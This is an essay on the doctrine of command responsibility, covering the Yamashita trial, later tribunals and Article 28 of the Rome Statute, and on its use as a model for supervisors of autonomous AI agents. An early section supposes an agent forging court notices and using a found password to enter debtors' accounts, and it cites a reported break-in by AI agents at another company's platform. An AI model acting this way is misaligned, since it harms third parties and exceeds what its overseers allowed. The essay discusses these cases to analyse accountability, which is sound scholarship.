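# Command responsibility as a model for supervisors of autonomous AI agents

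## What command responsibility is and why it is applied to AI agents

Command responsibility is a rule of international criminal law that makes superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Lawyers also call it superior responsibility, since it applies to civilians as well as soldiers. The rule took shape in trials after the Second World War, beginning with that of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945. Its most detailed text is now Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC). Much of the recent writing on the rule concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The question of whether supervisors should be held responsible for what an autonomous system does now also comes up in offices,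 where employees oversee AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

Under command responsibility, an officer who learns that a sergeant is shooting prisoners and does nothing may be guilty, even without having ordered or taken part in the shootings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* (2021), calls this an indirect form of responsibility and explains that armed forces normally operate under a command that is responsible for their conduct. A system for punishing violations would therefore have a large gap if commanders could ignore violations without being punished.

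### The elements

A prosecutor has to prove every element of command responsibility, but lawyers count the elements differently. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, the international lawyer Masoud Zamani lists three: the relationship between superior and subordinate, knowledge, and the failure to act. Counting the crime itself and causation, which is disputed, as separate elements makes five.

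- A superior had effective control over a subordinate. Effective control is the material ability to prevent or punish the subordinate's crimes. Formal title does not settle it: a person without any official post can have such control, and a person with a high one can lack it.
- The subordinate committed a crime, known as the underlying crime. Without it the superior's liability does not arise, however poor the supervision.
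- The superior knew of the crime or had constructive knowledge of it, meaning knowledge that the law attributes to a person who lacked it but had the means or the duty to obtain it. Legal texts express this with phrases such as "had reason to know" and "should have known".
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures, which are the steps within the superior's power that the law expects in the circumstances. Nobody has to do the impossible.
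- The failure helped to bring the crime about. Lawyers disagree on whether this is an element at all. The international tribunals of the 1990s, as the ICRC reports, required no direct causal link. Article 28, on the other hand, speaks of crimes committed "as a result of" the superior's failure, and the Peace and Justice Initiative, in *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility*, reads those words as a clear requirement at the ICC.

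### How it differs from other forms of liability

Suppose a private company guards a prison camp during a war, and the night-shift guards beat the prisoners, which is a war crime. A civilian manager runs the site.

Ordering, aiding and command responsibility are separate modes of liability, the legal routes by which a person answers for a crime. If the manager told the guards to commit the crime, the manager is liable for ordering it. If the manager gave no such instruction but switched off the cameras and left the cells unlocked, knowing what the guards intended, the manager is liable for aiding it. Both modes require the manager to have contributed to the crime. Command responsibility covers a manager who made no such contribution but received the camp doctor's notes on broken ribs each morning, had the power to dismiss or report the guards, and did nothing.

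If guards beat a prisoner in the course of their work, the prisoner may win damages from the company simply because it employed them. This is vicarious liability, which belongs mainly to civil law and falls on the employer. In common-law countries, the employer is generally liable even if its managers were careful or had no way of knowing. Vicarious liability still requires a wrong by an employee, but strict liability may not. For example, a statute might require a camp's operator to compensate every prisoner injured there, including one scalded by a boiler that burst through nobody's fault.

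Command responsibility is much harder to establish than either. The ICRC states that it is not a type of strict liability, and a court may not presume knowledge, though it can infer it from circumstantial evidence. A manager who had no means of learning about the beatings is not liable under it, and neither is one who found out and did everything in a manager's power to stop them and have the guards punished. A company can owe damages for an AI system's conduct without anyone examining what a particular employee knew, but command responsibility would apply to that employee personally, and liability would depend on what the employee knew and was able to do.

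### AI agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on other systems without approval for each step. A program that drafts a letter for a clerk to check and send is not an agent. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that a person sets the goal ("goal autonomy"), while the agent works out the means and revises them as information comes in ("solution autonomy"). The agent may recruit other AI systems to help, and it deals directly with the outside world, for instance by making payments.

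The developer is the organisation that built the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent, such as a bank or a hospital, and the supervisor is the natural person whom an organisation assigns to oversee one or more agents. Other firms often adapt the model to a particular use before it reaches the deployer. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", while Reed and colleagues call the organisation that uses the agent the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firms that adapt the model.

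Knowledge is spread along this chain. As Reed and colleagues point out, developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them, while the deployer knows its own business but may never hear of those failures. Some risks appear only when components from different firms interact. A supervisor usually works for the deployer rather than the developer, whose staff know the model best, and this will matter for any test of what the supervisor should have known.

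Supervisors of AI agents resemble military commanders in that they set a goal and leave the method to others. A commander orders a platoon to take a village, and the soldiers decide how. A supervisor in a credit department tells an agent to collect as many overdue invoices as it can by the end of the month. The agent might send reminders and offer discounts, but it might also forge court notices or enter a debtor's accounts with a password it found. Nobody ordered the forgery or knowingly helped with it, so liability for ordering or aiding does not fit the supervisor. But the supervisor failed to notice and intervene, which is the kind of failure that command responsibility punishes. Reed and colleagues cite the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company's platform as a real example of conduct that would be criminal if a person engaged in it.

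Agents also do more between human checks than they used to. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on a set of tasks that included far longer ones than before. Faisal (2026), describing the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. The week measures human labour, not the agent's running time, and the tasks have answers that a program or an expert can check. Everyday work is messier, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI and Google that imply far shorter tasks. But a supervisor who looks only at the finished product of a week's work sees very little of how the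 agent produced it.

Employers have always been responsible for work they delegate to staff. Reed and colleagues consider whether regulators could treat AI agents the same way, and find the comparison too simple. An agent can mistake correlation for cause in ways a trained employee would not. It may accept risks that its user would refuse, without anyone noticing beforehand. Its explanation of a decision may also have no connection with how it reached that decision, whereas a manager who asks a clerk why a payment went out usually learns something from the reply.

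### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described the underlying problem well before such agents existed. The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its argument starts from a condition most people accept, that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they have suitable control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.

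This condition is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it within that specification takes over control and, with it, responsibility. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down the house with a normally burning candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes.

When a machine learns while in use, it can be hard to hold either its operator or its manufacturer responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that for a growing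 class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close this gap. The argument also applies to today's agents, even when they don't learn while in use, because a supervisor who lets an agent choose how to do a task may be unable to predict what it will choose.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war, asking who should answer for an autonomous weapon that commits what would normally be a war crime. Sparrow considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and rejects them all. Sparrow allows that states could simply insist on blaming the officer, but officers would then sometimes carry the entire blame for actions over which they had no control. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow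 concludes that sending such weapons into war is unethical.

Not everyone accepts that the gap exists. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter on AI in general, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily produce a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Schulzke's answer depends on a military chain of command, and most businesses have no equivalent. A credit department has managers, but it may never have decided who can halt an agent, who reads its logs, or who must be told when something goes wrong.

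Command responsibility avoids part of Sparrow's objection because it holds the superior responsible for an omission, rather than treating the agent's act as the superior's own. The omission can be within a person's control even when the act was not. In a footnote, Matthias similarly allows that the lift's maker may still be at fault for selling it without adequate warning of the dangers. In the invoice example, the supervisor could not have predicted the forged notices. But if a debtor complained about the first one on Monday and the supervisor let the agent run until Friday, the supervisor is to blame for not stopping it sooner.

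Under command responsibility, a superior is not liable for harm that no one could have known of or stopped, because the elements of control and knowledge are not met. This spares the officer the injustice that Sparrow describes, but it leaves unresolved the very cases that Matthias had in mind. Such cases may also be common. Zamani argues that commanders often lack the technical understanding to anticipate what an autonomous weapon will do, so "should have known" may presuppose more foresight than any commander has. The same problem applies to civilian supervisors, though perhaps with less force, because an office supervisor can often read an agent's records and suspend it, which may be impossible with a weapon that is out of contact.

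Closer supervision would shrink the gap, but only up to a point. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He dismisses having an expert verify each result, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Similarly, a duty to approve every step would defeat the purpose for an employer who deploys an agent to save labour.

### Applying the law and borrowing its pattern

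Command responsibility covers only international crimes. Article 28, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, limits a superior's liability to "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court", which are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. An agent that forges court notices, leaks medical records or wipes a customer's database commits none of these crimes. Its supervisor would not be liable under the doctrine even after watching it happen and doing nothing, though other laws might well apply.

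The first of two separate questions is whether existing law applies to the acts of an AI agent. Among civilians, this could matter only in unusual settings, such as when a contractor's employee oversees an agent that proposes targets or sorts detainees in an armed conflict. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a machine can be a subordinate, which many lawyers doubt.

The other question is whether lawmakers could model a new civilian rule on the doctrine. For ordinary business harms, this is the only question that arises. Unlike a criminal court, a legislature could replace the underlying crime with a defined kind of damage, choose its own standard of knowledge, and impose a fine or a professional ban instead of prison. But with each departure, the rule could rely less on the doctrine's standing, which comes from dealing with atrocities that human beings committed under someone's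 authority. A rule with no crime and no human subordinate would need its own justification.

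## From the Yamashita trial to Article 28 of the Rome Statute

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944. American forces landed on the island of Leyte eleven days later and invaded Luzon, the main island, in January 1945. By late February organised resistance around Manila had ended, and the remnants of Yamashita's army gathered in the mountains. He surrendered on 3 September 1945, and less than six months later the Americans hanged him for failing to control his troops. Much of the later law, up to Article 28, concerns what a commander in his position must know and do.

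### Yamashita's command in the Philippines

During those eleven months Japanese forces murdered, raped and tortured civilians across the islands, starved prisoners, and burned homes, hospitals and churches. American prosecutors listed 123 groups of crimes. In the first item alone, they alleged the killing of more than 25,000 people in Batangas province. According to *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, a United Nations War Crimes Commission report, the defence hardly disputed that the atrocities had happened, but did dispute Yamashita's connection with them.

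Yamashita's lawyers said that he at first commanded only 120,000 of the roughly 300,000 Japanese troops on Luzon, and that air force and transport units joined him piecemeal over the winter. They blamed the massacres in Manila on naval troops, who came under him in early January 1945 and only for operations. He could order them to advance or retreat, but he could not discipline them or replace their officers. By then he had left the city for a place about 150 miles away. He testified that he had ordered the evacuation of Manila, without success.

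Yamashita also testified that he had known nothing of the crimes. He said that fighting a superior enemy took all his time, that he could not inspect his units, and that liaison with them gradually broke down until he was "completely out of touch with the situation". The prosecution replied that he had still received reports about guerrillas in Batangas, that troops had committed many of the atrocities close to his headquarters, and that he had never asked how his military police treated suspects. If the prosecution was right, he had poor contact with his forces but had not lost it altogether.

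Some witnesses tried to link Yamashita directly to the killings. One said he had heard Yamashita refuse to withdraw an order to kill all Filipinos, but the supposed interpreter of that conversation denied it took place. The head of Yamashita's legal section testified that he told him in December 1944 there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas. By his account, Yamashita nodded, and about 600 people then died without a proper trial. Yamashita denied this. His chief of staff testified that, after complaints about the military police, Yamashita had persuaded Tokyo to remove their commander. That showed some willingness to act, but also that he had heard of abuses in at least one part of his command.

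### The charge and the verdict

Prosecutors charged that Yamashita had "disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his troops, "permitting them to commit brutal atrocities". They did not have to show that he had ordered the atrocities. His lawyers twice asked the military commission to dismiss the case, arguing that he was accused of having been the commander, not of doing or failing to do anything.

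The prosecutor told the commission that the crimes were so notorious that Yamashita must have known of them if he had made any effort to do his job, and that if he did not know, it was because he "took affirmative action not to know". In the closing address, the prosecutor moved closer to a negligence argument, comparing a commander to anyone who controls a dangerous instrument and must take care that it does not injure others. He added that a general who could not control his troops had a duty to tell his superiors so that they could relieve him, and that there was no evidence Yamashita had done so.

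The commission consisted of five Army officers, none of them a lawyer. They heard 286 witnesses and accepted 423 exhibits, including affidavits from people whom the defence could not question. On 7 December 1945 they found Yamashita guilty. They said it would be absurd to consider a commander a murderer or rapist because one of his soldiers committed either crime. But where such crimes were widespread and a commander made no effective attempt "to discover and control the criminal acts", he might be criminally liable, depending on the nature of the crimes and the circumstances.

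The officers acknowledged the speed of the American advance and the poor state of Yamashita's army, and said that Japanese senior commanders seemed to "operate in a vacuum" with respect to their own troops. They formally concluded that troops under Yamashita's command had committed a series of atrocities, many under the methodical supervision of Japanese officers, and that he had "failed to provide effective control" as the circumstances required.

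Yamashita's lawyers asked for clemency, arguing that the commission had at worst described "unintentional ordinary negligence", for which death was a grossly disproportionate penalty. They also objected that nobody should be hanged for his army's customs merely because American generals worked differently. General Douglas MacArthur, who had to confirm the sentence, upheld it.

### The Supreme Court and its dissenters

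Yamashita's lawyers then took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled against him six to two on 4 February 1946. The Court considered whether the commission had authority to try him and whether the charge described a violation of the law of war, but it expressly declined to weigh the evidence of his guilt.

Chief Justice Stone, for the majority, reasoned that the law of war exists to protect civilians and prisoners, and that it would largely fail if the commander of an invading army could neglect their protection with impunity. He cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires a lawful army to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates" and an occupying commander to do everything in his power to maintain public order. From these and similar provisions, he derived a duty to take measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances".

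The words "within his power" limit the duty to what a commander can do. In a footnote, Stone cited a 1901 American military ruling that an officer was not guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had "the power to prevent" it. Stone did not address in the majority opinion whether the commander must also know of the crimes.

Justice Murphy's main objection was that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the crimes or even with knowing of them. Murphy found no precedent for such a charge, and he thought the Hague rules too vague to supply one, since several scholars took "responsible" to mean answerable to a higher authority. He also objected that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and that the victors were now condemning him for disorder they had largely created. Murphy warned that the same rule could one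 day be applied to an American president. But he conceded that "some element of knowledge or direct connection with the atrocities" would have made the problem entirely different.

Justice Rutledge agreed with Murphy about the charge but wrote mainly about the fairness of the trial. The defence had three weeks to prepare for 64 groups of alleged crimes. The prosecution then added 59 more, giving the defence a copy three days before the trial began, and the commission refused every request for a substantial adjournment. Rutledge treated knowledge as an essential element of the crime and saw no express finding of it. He pointed out that "permitting" could mean knowingly allowing the crimes or merely not preventing them.

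Rutledge also accepted defence counsel's statement that the only proof of knowledge came from affidavits and depositions. That was probably an overstatement, since *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* describes testimony on the point from several witnesses, though much of it was second-hand or contradicted by other witnesses.

### Why lawyers still disagree about the verdict

The commission's words support three accounts of why it convicted Yamashita. One is that it decided he knew of the crimes. The commission recalled the prosecution's evidence that crimes on such a scale must have been committed with his permission or on his secret orders. If it accepted this inference, it convicted him on ordinary circumstantial evidence, and the case adds little new law. But it presented the inference as the prosecution's position and never adopted it as a finding.

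On another account, they convicted him because he should have known about the crimes. Their references to a commander's attempt to "discover" crimes, and to generals in a vacuum, make most sense if ignorance could be a fault. The notes in *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* tend to support this account, concluding that he "either knew or had the means of knowing" of the crimes. The notes also cite an American legal encyclopedia for the principle that someone with enough information to prompt an inquiry may not deliberately avoid finding out more and then plead ignorance.

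Murphy and the defence believed that the commission had punished Yamashita for his position alone. The two formal conclusions support this reading, since neither mentions his state of mind. But if rank were enough, the commission would not have needed its remark about the single murder or rape, or its qualification that a commander must exercise the control that the circumstances require.

The second account fits the whole text best, but on that reading the decision is a weak precedent. The commission never said what Yamashita could have found out, from whom, or what he could then have done about it. A. Frank Reel, one of his lawyers, later wrote a book condemning the trial, and an American general prepared a rebuttal before the book appeared. The Supreme Court's ruling cannot settle the argument, because the Court reviewed the charge but not the evidence.

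### The German generals

Other countries' laws of the time were no more uniform. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* lists a French ordinance that covered superiors who had "organised or tolerated" crimes and a Dutch law that covered those who deliberately permitted them. A Chinese law referred only to failing in the duty to prevent crimes and did not mention whether the superior knew of them. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg gave fuller answers in two trials of German generals.

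The Hostages case concerned Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other officers who had commanded in south-eastern Europe, where German troops killed thousands of civilians in reprisal for guerrilla attacks. Reports of the killings had gone to the generals' headquarters. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records the tribunal's holding that a commander could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports sent to his headquarters for his benefit. If the reports were incomplete, he had to demand better ones, and he could not use his failure to do so as a defence.

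The tribunal also held that a general who was away from headquarters remained responsible for the results of his own orders and of any general policy he had laid down. He was not ordinarily responsible for a new decision that someone else had to make in an emergency, unless he approved of it once he found out. The judges doubted that a senior commander would let himself lose touch with his area in wartime, but they accepted that "unexpected contingencies" could cause it.

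These rules were demanding, partly because the generals governed occupied territory. The tribunal held them responsible for keeping order there even when the killers were SS units that took orders from Heinrich Himmler. The liability of an officer with purely tactical command depended much more on whether the unit was under his command.

The High Command judgment of October 1948 was more cautious. Prosecutors argued that the army's commanders must have known about the Einsatzgruppen, the SS squads that murdered Jews and others behind the German front, since one squad had killed some 90,000 people, largely within the area of a single army. The judges refused to presume this knowledge because the squads reported the mass murders to Berlin through their own channels and also did ordinary security work, and a high commander could not follow every detail of what went on below him. The tribunal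 therefore examined the evidence against each general separately and required proof of when he had learned of the crimes.

For cases of poor supervision, the High Command judges required "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates amounting to acquiescence", a much higher degree of fault than the ordinary negligence for which Yamashita's lawyers thought he had been hanged. The judges treated Yamashita's case with respect but distinguished it, because his own troops had committed the crimes and neither his superiors nor his government appeared to have restricted his authority. That description leaves out his limited powers over the sailors in Manila.

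The judgments in the Hostage and High Command cases differ less than their wording suggests. In both, the judges first asked what information had reached the commander's headquarters, a question the Manila commission had barely considered. List had the reports on file, while the reports of mass murder by the Einsatzgruppen bypassed the generals in the High Command case.

### The Medina court-martial

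The United States applied a narrower test when it tried one of its own officers. Captain Ernest Medina commanded the company whose soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai on 16 March 1968. By his own account, reproduced in the ICRC casebook, he had told them to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the crops. Witnesses disagreed about what else he had said.

The military judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, summarised the evidence on whether Medina had known of the killings. According to his summary, the prosecution placed Medina in and around the village from shortly after 7:30 a.m. It argued that he was able to control his troops throughout, but that after learning they were killing civilians, he waited until late in the morning to order a ceasefire. The prosecution added that the soldiers stopped firing when the order came, according to the copy of the summary kept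 by the online archive Digital History. This was good evidence that he could have stopped them earlier.

Howard told the jury of officers that Medina was liable only if he actually knew of the crimes and then wrongfully failed to act, and that being at the scene was not enough. According to a press report from the trial in August 1971, Howard ruled out liability for any killings before Medina became aware of them. This helped the defence considerably because witnesses were vague about the timing. Medina was found not guilty on all charges in September 1971, according to a headline in Famous Trials' *Testimony and Documents Relating To The Court Martial Of Ernest L. Medina*.

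The contrast with Yamashita is uncomfortable, because he was hanged despite being far from the scene with failing communications, while Medina was close to the killing, had a working radio and was acquitted. The instruction was also narrower than the US Army's guidance on the law of war, which, in a passage that Famous Trials reproduces, extends responsibility to a commander who "should have knowledge" of his troops' crimes. But the Army had charged Medina under its ordinary criminal law, not with a war crime, and the prosecution argued from his "actual awareness". The case is therefore poor evidence of the international standard, though it shows how much can depend on the knowledge test a judge chooses.

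### From Additional Protocol I to the Rome Statute

Two articles of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, were the first general treaty provisions on when a superior is liable for failing to act. Under Article 86, superiors can bear penal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures within their power and either knew of the breach or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. The ICRC's earlier draft used the phrase "should have known"; the final text ties liability more closely to information the superior already had.

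Article 87 sets out the duties behind that liability. States must require their commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them to the authorities. Commanders must also make sure their troops know the rules. The duties cover members of the armed forces under an officer's command and "other persons under their control", so they can arise from control as well as formal rank.

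The UN Security Council used simpler language when it created tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in 1994. Each tribunal's statute covered both generals and civilian officials in one sentence. It made superiors responsible if they "knew or had reason to know" that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had committed one, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish the offender.

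The drafters of the Rome Statute gave up that single rule. At the 1998 conference, the United States proposed a separate test for civilians, arguing that civilian superiors have no system of military discipline to enforce their orders. Delegates accepted the distinction, so Article 28 has two main paragraphs.

| | Military commanders | Other superiors |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Military commanders and people effectively acting as such | Superiors in any other relationship of authority, including civilians |
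| Authority over the offenders | Effective command and control, or effective authority and control | Effective authority and control |
| Knowledge | Knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
| Connection with the superior's work | No separate requirement | The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
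| Failure of control | The crimes resulted from a failure to exercise control properly | The same |
| Measures not taken | All necessary and reasonable measures within the superior's power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the competent authorities | The same |

A military commander can therefore be guilty if he did not know about the crimes but should have known in the circumstances, whereas a civilian superior who did not know must at least have disregarded clear information. The ICRC had drafted a "should have known" standard that states dropped in 1977. The Rome Statute restored it in 1998, but only for the military.

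### A superior who has lost contact

Yamashita's defence, which depended on broken communications, is most persuasive for the crimes in Manila in February 1945, when he was far away and the sailors there were barely under his command. It is much weaker for December 1944, when he was still in the city for most of the month. An interpreter from his legal section testified that in one week of that month Yamashita's headquarters dealt with about 2,000 Filipinos accused of being guerrillas, in proceedings that amounted to little more than a signature and a sentence. If the interpreter was right, broken communications do not explain how Yamashita could have been unaware of what was happening in his own headquarters.

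A superior who loses contact with his subordinates also remains answerable for what he did beforehand. The prosecutor in Manila emphasized Yamashita's broad order to suppress armed guerrillas, arguing that it would naturally lead to massacres unless someone supervised it. Yamashita replied that he had left the methods to his commanders. A general who expects to lose touch with his troops has more reason to give them narrow orders. Under the Hostages rule, he would remain responsible for crimes that followed from a policy he had set. The same applies to a supervisor who gives an AI agent a loosely worded goal and leaves it to run unwatched.

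Training is another safeguard that does not depend on a working radio. The international lawyer Quincy Wright, quoted in *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, argued that commanders must discipline their forces well enough that they obey the law even when control breaks down in battle. This is a sensible general standard, but it is hard on Yamashita, who faced the American invasion within two weeks of taking command and received some of his troops only during the invasion.

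Under Article 28, a court would have to consider these points unit by unit. For the army troops and the military police, the main question would be what Yamashita should have known, and his broken communications would be among "the circumstances at the time". For the sailors in Manila, the court would first have to decide whether he had effective control at all, because he could move them but not punish them. Distance alone would not decide the matter, though it later divided the ICC's judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops committed crimes in a neighbouring country while he stayed in his own.

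## How the doctrine treats civilian superiors

Yamashita and the German generals commanded troops, but tribunals in the same years also tried ministers and industrialists, whose authority came from a government post or a company. The judges said little about how much control over subordinates made a civilian liable for their crimes, so later courts had to decide.

### Ministers and industrialists after the Second World War

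Koki Hirota was Japan's foreign minister when its army took Nanking in December 1937 and began murdering and raping the inhabitants. Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had effective authority and control over the subordinates*, a collection of rulings, reproduces the Tokyo tribunal's findings on him. Hirota received reports of the atrocities at once and took them up with the War Ministry, which assured him that the atrocities would stop, but reports kept arriving for at least another month. The tribunal, which sentenced him to death, held that he should have insisted in cabinet on immediate action and that his inaction "amounted to criminal negligence".

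Hirota could not give a soldier an order or punish one, but the tribunal thought his seat in the cabinet was enough to hold him responsible. It applied the same reasoning to Mamoru Shigemitsu, a later foreign minister who suspected that Japan was mistreating prisoners of war. The judges wrote that Shigemitsu should have pressed the matter, "if necessary to the point of resigning". The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, dissented and would have acquitted Hirota. A modern court would probably agree with Röling, because the Rwanda tribunal later held that general influence does not amount to effective control.

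The industrialist Friedrich Flick had more direct power, because he controlled a large German coal and steel group that used forced labour. But the American judges who tried him at Nuremberg in 1947 did not hold him responsible for everything that happened in his plants. They found that cruel treatment had not prevailed there, and that the isolated cases ran against the management's policy. They did convict him over a railway wagon factory. His deputy, Bernhard Weiss, had sought more Soviet prisoners of war for it with Flick's knowledge and approval. The United Nations War Crimes Commission later read this as holding a superior liable for a subordinate's acts. It is a weak example, because Flick approved the plan and did not merely fail to stop it. His sentence of seven years also covered plunder and his payments to the SS.

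In 1948 a French tribunal convicted the steelmaker Hermann Roechling and two of his managers, partly for failing to act against the Gestapo's abuse of forced labourers from the company's works. None of the three could give the Gestapo orders. The court reasoned that one manager, Roechling's son-in-law, stood high enough in the company to obtain better treatment for the workers. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal later explained the case as an example of actual control without formal authority. The abusers were not company employees, however, so the case does not show that a workplace hierarchy is enough for liability.

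Karl Mummenthey managed a stone and brick company that belonged to the SS and used concentration camp prisoners as workers. The camp commanders served as its plant directors. When he pleaded ignorance of conditions in the plants, the American judges replied that "it was his duty to know". But Mummenthey was an SS officer as well as a manager, and few employers run a company that uses concentration camp labour.

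### The tea factory and the radio station

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) readily accepted that civilians could be superiors. Human Rights Watch reports that the judges relied on the general word "superior" in the tribunal's statute and on earlier guilty pleas, including a former prime minister's. It was harder to prove that a particular civilian had controlled the killers.

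Alfred Musema directed the Gisovu Tea Factory, a public enterprise, when the genocide of the Tutsi began in April 1994. Thousands of people fled to the nearby hills, where armed crowds repeatedly attacked them. Factory employees in company uniforms took part, and many attackers arrived in factory trucks.

According to the ICTR's *Factual Findings*, Musema had control over these employees mainly because he could hire and dismiss them. He could have removed those who took part, or threatened to, and tried to stop them from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms. The judges did not extend this finding to the villagers who worked on the surrounding tea plantations. Although the villagers saw Musema as a powerful man, the prosecution had not proved that he controlled them.

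A workplace hierarchy was therefore enough to make the employees Musema's subordinates. The judges found that his legal authority covered employees on factory premises, or elsewhere while they carried out their professional duties, but they did not explain how it extended to killing refugees on a hillside, which was not part of a tea worker's duties. The trucks and uniforms seem to have connected the killings to the workplace, along with the threat of dismissal, since a director can dismiss an employee for conduct anywhere.

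Musema was also present at every attack for which the judges held him liable as a superior, usually with a rifle, according to the ICTR's *Legal Findings*. He came closest to mere inaction at Mumataba Hill, where he stayed by his car while between 120 and 150 people, including his employees, attacked some 2,000 to 3,000 refugees. Even there, the judges also convicted him of aiding the attack by his presence. Superior responsibility added little to the case against him, and the judgment gives almost no guidance on a director who stays in his office and ignores rumours of attacks. Musema received a life sentence in January 2000, as *Musema Judgement on Appeal to Be Handed Down Friday* (2001) records. The appeal judges quashed one of his convictions but upheld the sentence.

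A civilian superior can be liable even if he was not present, as Ferdinand Nahimana's case shows. He was a historian and a founder of RTLM, the radio station that urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. The trial judges sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2003. In 2007 the appeal judges set aside most of his convictions and reduced the sentence to 30 years, but they upheld his liability as a superior for what the station's staff broadcast after 6 April 1994. An episode from the summer of 1994 weighed heavily against him. The station had been attacking the UN peacekeepers on air, and it stopped after Nahimana intervened, which meant he could have tried to stop the other broadcasts too.

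Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had helped run the station with Nahimana, and the trial judges convicted him as a superior too. The appeal judges reversed that finding because nobody had proved that he still controlled the staff once the genocide had begun. The two men had held similar positions at the station, but only Nahimana had shown that the staff would obey him.

### How much control a civilian needs

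In 1998, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that civilian superiors are liable under the doctrine only if their control over subordinates is "similar to that of military commanders". The phrase is ambiguous because control can be similar in strength or in form. The difference matters because few civilians run organizations structured like an army.

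The Rwanda tribunal took up the ambiguity in the trial of Ignace Bagilishema, the mayor of Mabanza. The trial judges looked for signs of a military-style command, such as a practice of giving and obeying orders and an expectation that disobedience would lead to discipline. They thought these signs separated real superiors from "mere rabble-rousers". They found none between the mayor and the employees of his commune, and acquitted him. In 2002 the appeal judges upheld the acquittal but rejected this reasoning. They held that a civilian superior must have the same degree of control as a commander, which is effective control, but that the control need not be of the same nature.

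Civilian superiors can have the required degree of control with weaker powers than military commanders have. In the case of Zlatko Aleksovski, who ran a prison in Bosnia, the trial judges said that a civilian could not be expected to have an officer's disciplinary powers. It could be enough that the civilian's position required him to report crimes and that his reports were likely to lead to an investigation or disciplinary action. Many middle managers would meet that standard. The Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes a more demanding passage from the same judgment, in which the judges infer authority from a superior's ability to give the offenders orders and punish them.

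Courts have often acquitted civilians who clearly had authority over others at work. Hormisdas Nsengimana was the rector of a Rwandan school, with authority over its watchmen and handymen. He could reprimand them and could suspend contract workers while the ministry decided whether to dismiss them. He had also suspended five students after machetes were found under their mattresses. The judges accepted these facts but did not find it proved beyond reasonable doubt that he had effective control over the staff or the students. Gérard Ntakirutimana, a doctor, had taken charge of a hospital around the time of the massacres, but no witness had shown that he controlled anyone there. These rulings, collected by Case Matrix Network, suggest that a person's position in a workplace hierarchy is good evidence of control but does not prove it. *Superior Responsibility of Civilians for International Crimes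 Committed in Civilian Settings* (Ronen, 2021) also identifies the superior-subordinate relationship as a particular difficulty in civilian settings, but argues that the doctrine should still cover civilians.

### Crimes outside work

Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute adds a limit that the earlier tribunals did not have. The crimes must have concerned "activities that were within the effective responsibility and control of the superior" (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). *Proposal Submitted by the United States of America for Article 25* (United Nations, 1998) had referred to the superior's "official responsibility". Under the final wording, a court looks at what the superior actually ran, which may be more or less than the job description.

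Kortfält's 2017 lecture *ICC Statute Article 28(b)* explains that a civilian superior has authority over people only while they are at work or doing work-related tasks elsewhere, whereas a commander has it day and night. For example, if workers at a paint factory take part in a genocide in their free time, and what they do has no connection with their jobs, their boss is not liable as a superior.

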